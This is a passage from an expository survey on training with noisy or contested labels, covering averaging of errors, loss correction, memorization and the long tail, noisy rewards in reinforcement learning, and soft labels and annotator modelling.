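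A lead this small can disappear in a small set. Among 1,010 labels for pictures of a 3, the expected counts are 110 for "3" and 100 for each wrong digit, but the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 14 through chance. Among 101,000 labels, the expected lead is 1,000 and the chance variation is only about 145, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of labels while the chance variation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

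A network pools evidence from similar pictures, much as if it were counting the labels for each one. Under the usual penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the label, the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. An ideally trained network would give a picture of a 3 a 10.9% probability of being a 3 and a 9.9% probability of being each other digit. Its most probable answer would be right, though its confidence would be very low.

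### Experiments with massive noise

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on image sets in which random labels outnumbered correct ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, their best network classified 91% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. With ten random labels for each correct one, accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was 85%. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, the right class was among the network's five most probable answers 70% of the time. Larger networks tolerated more noise. A perceptron, the simplest network in the comparison, was only 40% accurate on the digits with the noisiest labels.

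This robustness takes a lot of extra data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50, so the whole training set grew from 22,000 labels to 510,000. The square-root rule predicts about this increase. If the lead shrinks to a fifth of its size, it takes about 25 times as many labels to make it equally clear.

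Rolnick and colleagues suggest that much of the cancelling happens within a batch, the group of examples over which the training procedure averages before each adjustment. The adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, leaving those from the correct labels. Consistent with this, networks trained with larger batches were more robust.

They also tried errors that favoured particular digits, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. In all these experiments, however, the chance of an error depended on nothing about a picture except, at most, which digit it showed.

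The design also differs from most labelling projects because Rolnick and colleagues added random labels without removing any correct ones. When owners label a fixed number of examples, each error takes the place of a correct label. In the experiments, losing correct labels did more damage than adding random ones, and for the same number of labels, clean ones always gave better results.

### The limit for uniform noise

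Uniform noise has a sharp limit. With *K* classes and an error probability of α, an example receives its correct label with probability 1 − α and each wrong label with probability α/(*K* − 1). The correct label is the most common one if

1 − α > α/(*K* − 1), which is the same as α < (*K* − 1)/*K*

The limit on the share of wrong labels is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. It rises with the number of classes because the same number of errors is spread over more wrong answers. At the limit, every label is equally common, so the labels contain no information about the right answer. The digits with 100 random labels for each correct one were just below the limit, with 89.1% of their labels wrong.

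The same limit applies to ambiguous examples. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that an example truly belongs to class *k*, and *q*ₖ the probability that its observed label is *k*. Then

*q*ₖ = α/(*K* − 1) + (1 − α − α/(*K* − 1)) × *p*ₖ

Below the limit, the factor multiplying *p*ₖ is positive, so the classes keep their order, though the noise brings their probabilities closer together. For example, if three classes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and 40% of labels are wrong, the observed labels will have probabilities of 40%, 32% and 28%.

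*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to prove that some networks approach the lowest possible error rate as the data grow, at any level of uniform noise below the limit. The proof covers networks whose predicted probabilities converge to the true frequencies of the observed labels. It does not establish how many examples a particular task needs.

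Having many classes gives much less protection when errors are concentrated. If every mislabelled 3 is labelled 4, and every mislabelled 4 is labelled 5, each of these digits has only one wrong label, and the limit falls to 50%, even with ten digits.

### Correcting for known error rates

More data may not be enough to overcome class-dependent noise. Suppose that 55% of borderline comments of a certain type are truly unacceptable. The annotators who pass 20% of unacceptable comments and wrongly condemn 1.25% of acceptable ones will label only 44.6% of this type "unacceptable" (0.8 × 55% + 0.0125 × 45%), so a model that matches the labels perfectly will call these comments acceptable. It will choose "unacceptable" only for types of comment where at least 62% are truly unacceptable.

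If the owners know the two error rates, they can remove this bias by changing the penalty used in training. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave a correction that works for any penalty when there are two classes. Let *a* be the chance that annotators mark an acceptable comment unacceptable, *u* the chance that they mark an unacceptable one acceptable, and *L* the ordinary penalty for each label. For a comment recorded as unacceptable, the corrected penalty is

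[(1 − *a*) × *L*(unacceptable) − *u* × *L*(acceptable)] / (1 − *a* − *u*)

For a comment recorded as acceptable, it is

[(1 − *u*) × *L*(acceptable) − *a* × *L*(unacceptable)] / (1 − *a* − *u*)

Suppose the model gives a truly unacceptable comment a 90% probability of being unacceptable. With the correct label, the ordinary penalty would be 0.105. The corrected penalty is −0.453 if annotators labelled the comment unacceptable, which happens 80% of the time, and 2.337 if they labelled it acceptable. The average is 0.8 × (−0.453) + 0.2 × 2.337 = 0.105, the same as with correct labels. The method makes the errors cancel on average, as they do under uniform noise, without identifying which labels are wrong.

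Natarajan and colleagues reached more than 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted. The correction becomes less stable as *a* + *u* approaches 1, because the division then magnifies chance fluctuations. It also depends on good estimates of the error rates, which the owners might get from a trusted set or from the joint distribution that confident learning produces. It assumes that these rates are the same for every comment in a class.

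### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Without that assumption, the owners would need a separate error rate for every type of example. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, asked how well any method could do in this situation. Their answer depends on a quantity called relative signal strength, which measures how much of the true label's lead remains in the observed labels. For two classes it is

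(*q* − ½) / (*p* − ½)

or zero if that ratio is negative. Here *p* is the true probability of one of the classes and *q* is its probability among the observed labels. If 90% of a certain type of comment are unacceptable but annotators give only 70% of them that label, the signal strength is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If annotators give fewer than half of them that label, the signal strength is zero.

Suppose the signal strength is above some value κ for all but a share ε of the examples. Zhu and colleagues consider the simplest possible method, which picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest observed labels and treats them all as correct. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by no more than

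ε + (1/κ) × √(*V*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of labels and *V* measures the complexity of the set of classifiers. They also prove that no method using only the noisy labels can guarantee a much better result without further assumptions. Its worst-case excess error includes at least ε(*K* − 1)/*K*, plus a term that shrinks at the same rate as *n* grows. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion with a less detailed analysis.

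The second part of the bound gives the number of extra labels needed to make up for random errors. With two classes and uniform noise, κ is 1 minus twice the error rate, and the number of labels needed for the same guarantee grows as 1/κ². A set with 5% errors needs about 1.2 times as many labels as a clean one. At 20% the factor is 2.8, and at 40% it is 25. Buying more labels is therefore a reasonable substitute for cleaning when the error rate is low, but it becomes expensive as the rate rises.

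The first part, ε, doesn't shrink however many labels the owners buy. The sarcastic insults in the comment example have no signal, because annotators passed 50 of the 60. "Nearly optimal" means only that other methods without outside information have the same limit. A method given the error rates or a trusted set can do better, so loss correction doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Memorization and early stopping

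The main objection to this view is that networks can memorize wrong labels. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with completely random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce almost all of the labels. A network that has memorized a wrong label gives it a probability close to 100%, so correct labels on similar images no longer average the error out.

Rolnick and colleagues' main experiments reused the same pictures to make the noisy examples, so one picture might appear once with its correct label and 100 times with random ones. This gave the network little opportunity to memorize the wrong labels, because no network can reproduce contradictory labels for the same input. They repeated the test with a different picture for every noisy label and found essentially the same accuracy. But that test started from 2,500 correct labels, and MNIST has 60,000 training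 pictures, so it can't have used more than 23 noisy labels for each correct one.

Memorization comes late in training, which some detectors exploit and which also helps large learners average errors out. Priebe and colleagues cite Sheng Liu and colleagues (2020), who found that correctly labelled examples dominate the early adjustments to the network and wrongly labelled ones dominate the later ones. At first, thousands of correctly labelled 3s all produce similar changes. Once the network classifies them well, their penalties are small, and most of the remaining penalty comes from the wrong labels, which the network can only fit one at a time.

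Developers can therefore limit the damage with early stopping, which means measuring accuracy on held-out examples during training and stopping when it no longer improves. This works even if the held-out labels contain uniform noise, because such noise lowers the measured accuracy of better and worse models without changing their order. Priebe and colleagues also describe a proof that early stopping makes a simple network robust to error rates of up to 1/(4(*K* − 1)). For ten classes that is 2.8%, far below the 90% limit, though the proof also covers class-dependent noise.

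Another remedy is to keep the noisy labels away from most of the network. Zhu and colleagues left DINOv2, a model that had learned to represent images without any labels, unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, treating all the labels as correct. A full network trained on the same labels lost accuracy as the noise increased, but the linear classifier lost hardly any.

This also worked with human errors. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by people, the linear classifier was 95.7% accurate with the worst set of labels, 40% of which were wrong, and about 98.7% accurate with the less noisy sets. On a related set with 100 classes it scored 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier method. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even among the worst labels, the signal was zero for at most 4% of the images. So for most images, the correct label was still the one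 annotators were most likely to choose. The result also depends heavily on DINOv2, which was trained without the noisy labels.

### Models that surpass their teachers

If errors cancel, a model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language models to predict the next move in games on the chess website Lichess between players below a certain rating. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, without the rules or any information about how strong the players were.

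Such a model outputs a probability for each possible move, and a setting called the temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1 it picks each move as often as its probability implies, so it copies the mixture of good and bad moves in its training data. Near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which copies its experts' average behaviour exactly can't outperform the best of them, but that a model which chooses the most probable answer sometimes can.

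At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, each measured over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The low temperature made little difference to most moves but considerably raised the chance of winning in a few positions. One would expect this if weak players usually make reasonable moves and commit different blunders at critical moments.

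The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these stronger players' moves were less varied, and suggest that this is why. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

One of their propositions shows that a single teacher can be enough. Suppose an expert gives the best answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all the possible answers, including the best one. With ten possible answers and ρ = 0.5, the expert is right 55% of the time and gives each wrong answer 5% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies and always chooses the most probable answer will be right every time. The same holds for any ρ below 1, and ρ = 100/101 gives the 10.9% and 9.9% in the digits example.

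Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a model can outperform its sources:

- Skill denoising: everyone answers the same kinds of question, and their separate mistakes cancel.
- Skill selection: people write mostly about what they know, so the best-informed answers are also the most frequent.
- Skill generalization: the model combines facts from different people to answer questions that none of them could.

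They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. For denoising, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had a separately generated false belief about each of the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The right answer appeared only about a fifth of the time, but the wrong answers varied so much that few appeared as often as the right one.

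Denoising requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make others more likely to make the same one. If 60 out of 100 annotators share a misconception, the most probable answer is wrong, and a model that always chooses it will be wrong every time instead of 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions.

Selection can still work in that case, because experts write more about their subject than people who misunderstand it do. In the simulation, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their specialities. This is less useful for labelled datasets, because annotators usually label whatever examples they receive and so don't contribute more labels on the subjects they know best.

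Generalization was the hardest to achieve. When a question required two facts known to different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. The chess experiment shows only denoising, and Zhang and colleagues say it offers no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert.

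### Fine-tuning language models on wrong labels

Developers often adapt a pretrained language model with a few thousand labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how many errors such a set can contain. Their model reads a message, such as a customer's request, and chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle it. They trained it on 2,818 examples with different shares of wrong labels:

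| Wrong labels in training | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 |
| 20%, each replaced by the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

The first loss is too small to distinguish from zero. As the theory predicts, the errors also made the model less confident, and errors concentrated on one wrong class did more harm than errors spread across several.

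With so few examples, however, averaging recovered less accuracy than cleaning could have. The model was about 78% accurate when trained with 40% of the labels wrong and roughly 1,700 correct, but 84.8% accurate when trained on only 1,413 labels, all correct. Removing all the wrong labels would therefore have raised accuracy by more than six points, if a detector could have found them. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and a language model wrote all the messages and labels, so the results may not apply to human errors.

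*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports much greater sensitivity to errors. When just 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, the accuracy and safety of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o fell sharply. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o already gave nearly perfect answers in the areas tested, so the correct examples could do little to offset the harm from the wrong ones. Khan and Misri's model was right only 69.4% of the time before training, so it had much to learn from the correct labels.

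### Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with a key, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. If the key is wrong, training can reward a mistake and penalize a correct solution.

Early results suggested that incorrect rewards hardly mattered. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Training with correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points, and training with completely random rewards raised it by 21.4. But models from other families improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

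Cancelling errors can't explain that gain, because random rewards contain no correct signal. The review lists three competing explanations. The training procedure may have strengthened the model's existing, useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model from Meta. Or stronger models may benefit more from this kind of training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have failed to reproduce the improvement consistently.

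*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) traces at least part of the effect to the model being trained. Two versions of the same language model, taken from different points in its development, received the same responses and the same random rewards, but the results differed.

A related claim was that models could learn from answer keys that were all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the keys used in that research. In a sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the checking program had failed to match the same answer in a different format. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the set and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than a version trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded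 only for putting its answer in a box. A version trained with random numbers as keys did worse than the model had before training.

Smaller shares of wrong keys did less damage, with a loss of 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports better results for this middle range. It replaced correct keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models did worse once half the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama also learned the wrong keys almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests memorization. The two papers partly use different measures, since a model can improve on its starting point and still fall well short of what it would have achieved with correct keys.

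Loss correction has an equivalent here. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, simulated a checker that randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. They replaced each reward *R* of 0 or 1 with

(*R* − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

which makes a reward of 1 worth 1.29 and a reward of 0 worth −0.14. On average, a right answer then earns exactly 1 and a wrong one 0. Models trained with this correction, or with a related one that uses only the rejection rate, performed almost as well as those trained with perfect rewards.

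Zhu and Kang tried the related correction on data with half the keys wrong and supplied the true error rates, but it brought no consistent improvement. This is probably because a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up, so repeated attempts don't average the error out as they would if it were random each time.

They then studied human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372. Five language models trained on the original 600 were between 5.7% and 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected versions, and the reward correction did not reliably close the gap.

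## The view that unusual labels should be kept

Cleaning removes labels that do not fit the rest of the set, and averaging lets more common labels outweigh them. Either can lose useful information. An unusual label may be the correct one for a rare kind of example that the model has no other chance to learn. It may also record a judgment that many people share, on a question with no single right answer. These two reasons for keeping unusual labels need separate arguments, because the first depends on every example having a true label and the second on some examples having no single true label.

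### Rare examples and the long tail

Most large datasets are long-tailed, meaning that they contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. In a set of bird pictures, for instance, some combinations of species, angle and background appear only once. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learning algorithm trained on such data must fit single examples, including some that look like errors, to get close to the lowest possible error rate.

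One argument for keeping unusual labels starts from the assumption that a model may do badly on a kind of example until it has seen at least one. When a kind appears only once in the training set, that example is valuable if the kind will come up again, but nearly worthless if the kind is so rare that it hardly ever will. Nobody can tell from the training set which of these kinds will come up again, because each appears in it exactly once.

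Suppose that 100 unusual kinds of comment each make up 0.1% of everything posted on the website, and that 10,000 rarer kinds each make up 0.001%. In a training set of 1,000 comments, about 37 of the 100 kinds will appear exactly once, and so will about 99 of the 10,000. Learning from the 37 prepares a model for 3.7% of future comments, while learning from the 99 prepares it for only 0.1%. The owners can't tell which comments belong to which group, because all 136 resemble nothing else in the set.

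Feldman calculates what it costs to ignore such examples. Let α be the frequency of a kind and *n* the size of the training set. The expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over all kinds. He proves that a model's expected error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at least τ₁ for each single example whose label it fails to reproduce. In the comment example τ₁ is about 0.00028, so a model that gets all 136 wrong adds 3.8 percentage points to its error rate.

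He also works out a standard long-tailed case, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 points above the lowest possible rate. That lowest rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common classes.

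The argument extends to examples that may be mislabelled. If the recorded label on a single example is more likely to be right than any other by a margin κ, not fitting it lowers expected accuracy by κ times as much as it would if the label were certain to be right. With two possible labels and an 80% chance that the recorded one is right, κ is 0.6, so fitting the label still improves expected accuracy. The model will reproduce some errors as a result, but it has no better information about that kind of example.

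The argument for keeping unusual labels does not apply to every outlier. When a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a model can learn the right label from them, and Feldman accepts that memorizing the wrong one can then do harm. The two odd labels among the 40 comments containing the same insult are therefore still suspect. The argument does apply to the friendly "You idiot" comment, because the set contains almost nothing else like it. The theory is also best suited to sets with few errors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorizing errors may make a model worse when the noise rate is high.

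### What networks lose when they can't memorize

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They define the memorization of training example *i* as

mem(*i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ | trained with *i*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ | trained without *i*]

where *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the label that the trained network gives to the example and *y*ᵢ is the observed label. If 95% of networks trained with a picture reproduce its label, but only 25% of those trained without it do, its memorization value is 0.7. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is the same difference, measured on the test picture's label.

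Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures, then compared the networks trained with a given picture to those trained without it. This avoided leaving out each picture in turn, which would have taken millions of training runs.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Networks usually reproduce nearly all their training labels, so a high value mostly means that networks trained without the image don't predict its given label. Detectors that use cross-validation treat this as a sign of error. Some of the highly memorized images were mislabelled or very ambiguous, but removing the whole group lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random.

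Measuring the influence of individual training examples gives a more direct test. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs included 888 test images, 774 of which depended that strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

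Part of this loss comes from a flaw in the benchmark. The pairs with the highest influence, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, there were only 35 high-influence pairs. That fits the theory, since a network gains little from memorizing when the set has few rare kinds of example.

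Another of their experiments casts doubt on separating errors from rare cases by looking inside a network. They retrained only the last layer of a trained network, using the network's internal representations of CIFAR-100 images. Just 38 images then had memorization values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most of the memorization had happened in the earlier layers, which had moved the representation of each memorized image close to those of other images with the same label. This weakens ALED's reason for ignoring the last layer, although ALED did well in its own tests.

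The evidence now covers language as well as images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts research on language as further support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

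### Does cleaning remove more data from small groups?

If detectors mistake rare examples for errors, cleaning could remove more of the data on people who appear rarely in a dataset. Chibane and colleagues found that uncalibrated detectors discard rare classes faster than common ones, and they warn that a minority class or group might disappear from the filtered set. *LEMoN* (2024), which introduces a detector for images with captions, also warns that such tools may flag rare concepts, dialect phrases and pictures of minority groups. Neither warning about groups of people is based on measurements.

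The largest direct study had mixed results. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues ran cleanlab on five sets of census, credit and health records. They compared people by sex, race and age, and called one group in each comparison, such as men or white people, privileged. In most comparisons, cleanlab flagged a larger share of labels in the privileged group, the opposite of what the warnings predict. The errors may be spread fairly evenly across groups, or the detectors may recognize only the kinds of error typical of the majority. Guha and colleagues couldn't determine whether either explanation was right, because nobody knows the correct labels for these records.

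They then reversed the flagged labels in the training data and compared the models before and after. Accuracy improved in most cases, but the effect on fairness depended on the measure. In lending, one measure compares the share of creditworthy applicants in each group whom the model approves, and cleaning usually narrowed that gap. Another compares the share of approved applicants in each group who are creditworthy, and cleaning usually widened that gap. The study is only an indirect test of the long-tail argument, because the researchers reversed labels instead of deleting examples and some of the disadvantaged groups, such as women, are not small.

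Research on privacy also offers evidence for this view. Differentially private training strictly limits how much any single example can change the model, so the model can't memorize individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He also cites a finding that such losses are larger for groups with fewer examples. Early stopping and other protections against wrong labels may cause similar losses, since they too limit memorization.

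Leaving every label alone can also harm small groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) points out that if errors are more common in one group, a model can learn to associate the wrong labels with that group. *LEMoN* recommends sending flagged examples to experts instead of deleting them automatically. Feldman's objection concerns what a learner can infer from the training set alone, so expert review answers much of it. A bird expert, for example, can often recognize a rare species in a picture to which the model assigns a low probability.

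### Contested examples

An expert helps less when the question has no single answer. In the 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie", Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation, including that each example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for research on this subject, which different fields had studied under different names. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

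Plank accepts that a single correct label makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but argues that it often makes less sense for language. In one of her examples, a person asked whether everything is OK replies that they are just mad at their agent, which some annotators could reasonably read as a yes and others as a no. She also cites a study in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their labels varied plausibly in at least 20% of the data. On this view, slips of attention are still errors, but annotators usually give their best judgment and differ because the example is ambiguous, they are unsure, or they hold different opinions.

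A majority vote does not record who dissented. Suppose 100 annotators judge a joke about an ethnic group, and 30 of them belong to that group. Seventy annotators find the joke acceptable and 30 do not, but 24 of the objectors belong to the group. The recorded label is "acceptable", although 80% of the annotators from the group objected.

More sophisticated ways of combining labels can make this worse. If members of the group object to many such jokes and most other annotators do not, Dawid and Skene's method will estimate that the group's members are less accurate and give their votes less weight.

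Plank notes that removing comments with low agreement wastes data, and she cites evidence that models trained only on high-agreement examples can perform worse. She also points to the dataset cartography work, which found that training on ambiguous examples helped models handle unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Training on soft labels

The simplest way to keep the dissenting votes is to train on a soft label. The penalty is then the cross-entropy

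−Σₖ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *q*ₖ is the share of annotators who chose label *k* and *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives it. For the joke, *q* is 0.7 for "acceptable" and 0.3 for "unacceptable". If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765. Other predictions compare as follows:

| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
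|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

The penalty keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the majority label, but with the soft label it is lowest at a probability of 0.70, so training discourages the model from being more confident than the annotators were as a group. Training on the 100 separate labels with the ordinary penalty has the same effect on average, so the effect depends on keeping the 30 dissenting labels in the set.

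The best-known early test is from 2019, when Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10 and released them as CIFAR-10H. Networks trained on these soft labels, which record how people's answers were divided, did better than networks trained on single labels, both on pictures from other sources and on pictures that an attacker had subtly altered.

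Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, later used CIFAR-10H to examine where leading models fail. They score each image as

1 − (share for the recorded label) + (share for the most popular other label)

which is 0 if everyone agrees with the recorded label, 1 if another label is equally popular and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. The joke would score 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. The images that the models misclassified scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, so the models tended to fail where people disagreed. Scoring a model only against single labels counts some of these defensible answers as plain mistakes.

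### Modelling individual annotators

A soft label records how many annotators were in the minority, but not who they were. The joke would have the same 70/30 label whether or not the 30 objectors had anything in common. In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran proposed a network with shared main layers and a separate output for each annotator. Each output is trained only on that annotator's labels, and a majority vote of the outputs gives a single answer. On seven binary classification tasks, this method matched or beat training on majority labels. The spread of the outputs also predicted disagreement between annotators better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

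Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced the same year, lets the owners decide whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The owners then specify a jury, such as twelve people, half of them from the group that a comment is about. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

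The jury's composition can decide the outcome. In the joke example, 80% of the group's members object, compared with 6 of the other 70 annotators, or about 9%. A jury of six group members and six others would have 5.3 objectors on average, so the joke would usually stay up. With eight group members and four others, the average would be 6.7, and the joke would usually come down. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to design juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. In a majority vote, the jury is whoever happened to label the data, and the data's owners may never have considered who those people were.

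### The 2025 shared task

Both kinds of method depend on how well a model can predict human judgments. Learning With Disagreements, a series of public competitions, tests this. Plank had complained that most papers on label variation still scored their models against single labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, which scored only predictions of soft labels and of individual annotators' labels. The competition also dropped cross-entropy as a score because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For example, a perfect prediction for the joke has a cross-entropy of 0.611 instead of zero. The new scores measure the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, so a perfect prediction always scores zero.

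Fifteen teams took part, and there were four datasets. The table gives the errors in predicting individual annotators' labels. For irony and inference these are error rates, and for sarcasm and paraphrase they are the average distance from the annotator's score as a fraction of the scale.

| Task | Annotators | Best system | Always the most frequent label | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
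| Sarcasm in conversation | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

On the irony data, the best system predicted about 71% of the individual labels correctly, while always giving the most frequent label would have got 68%. Only the winning team did significantly better than that baseline. Results were much stronger on the two sets with only four annotators, each of whom had labelled nearly everything. Those annotators had also written explanations of their labels, which the leading systems used and which most datasets lack.

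The top three teams overall all built their soft labels by predicting each annotator's labels and combining them. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), showed a language model ten examples of an annotator's earlier labels and asked it to label a new example as that person would. But a team that trained directly on the soft labels, with no information about the annotators, tied for first place on the irony set.

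The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. This matters for jury learning, in which owners choose jurors by group even though the predictions may depend mostly on each person's own record. Leonardelli and colleagues also note that every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data. The competition therefore did not test how well a system predicts the judgments of people it has not seen before, such as most of a website's users.

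### Careless labels and single answers

Careless annotation can produce the same soft label as real variation. If 60 of 100 annotators click at random on a comment that is plainly acceptable, about 30 of them will mark it unacceptable, giving the same 70/30 split as the joke. Much of the disagreement over film reviews disappeared when Chong and colleagues used better-screened annotators. A model trained on the original soft labels would have learned to make uncertain predictions about unambiguous reviews.

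Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue against keeping every label, though they agree that some disagreement is worth keeping. They divide labelling tasks into three kinds. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement should count as error. Saying what a photograph shows mostly means following clear rules, but some pictures are ambiguous. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on the annotator's own experience and beliefs, so the spread of answers is part of the result.

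Kraus and Kroll expect some labels to be mistakes even in the most subjective tasks. They recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study in which researchers look into the cause of each disagreement. But they warn against trying to remove disagreement by defining everything in detail. They cite a project on television violence whose coders mostly agreed with each other but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

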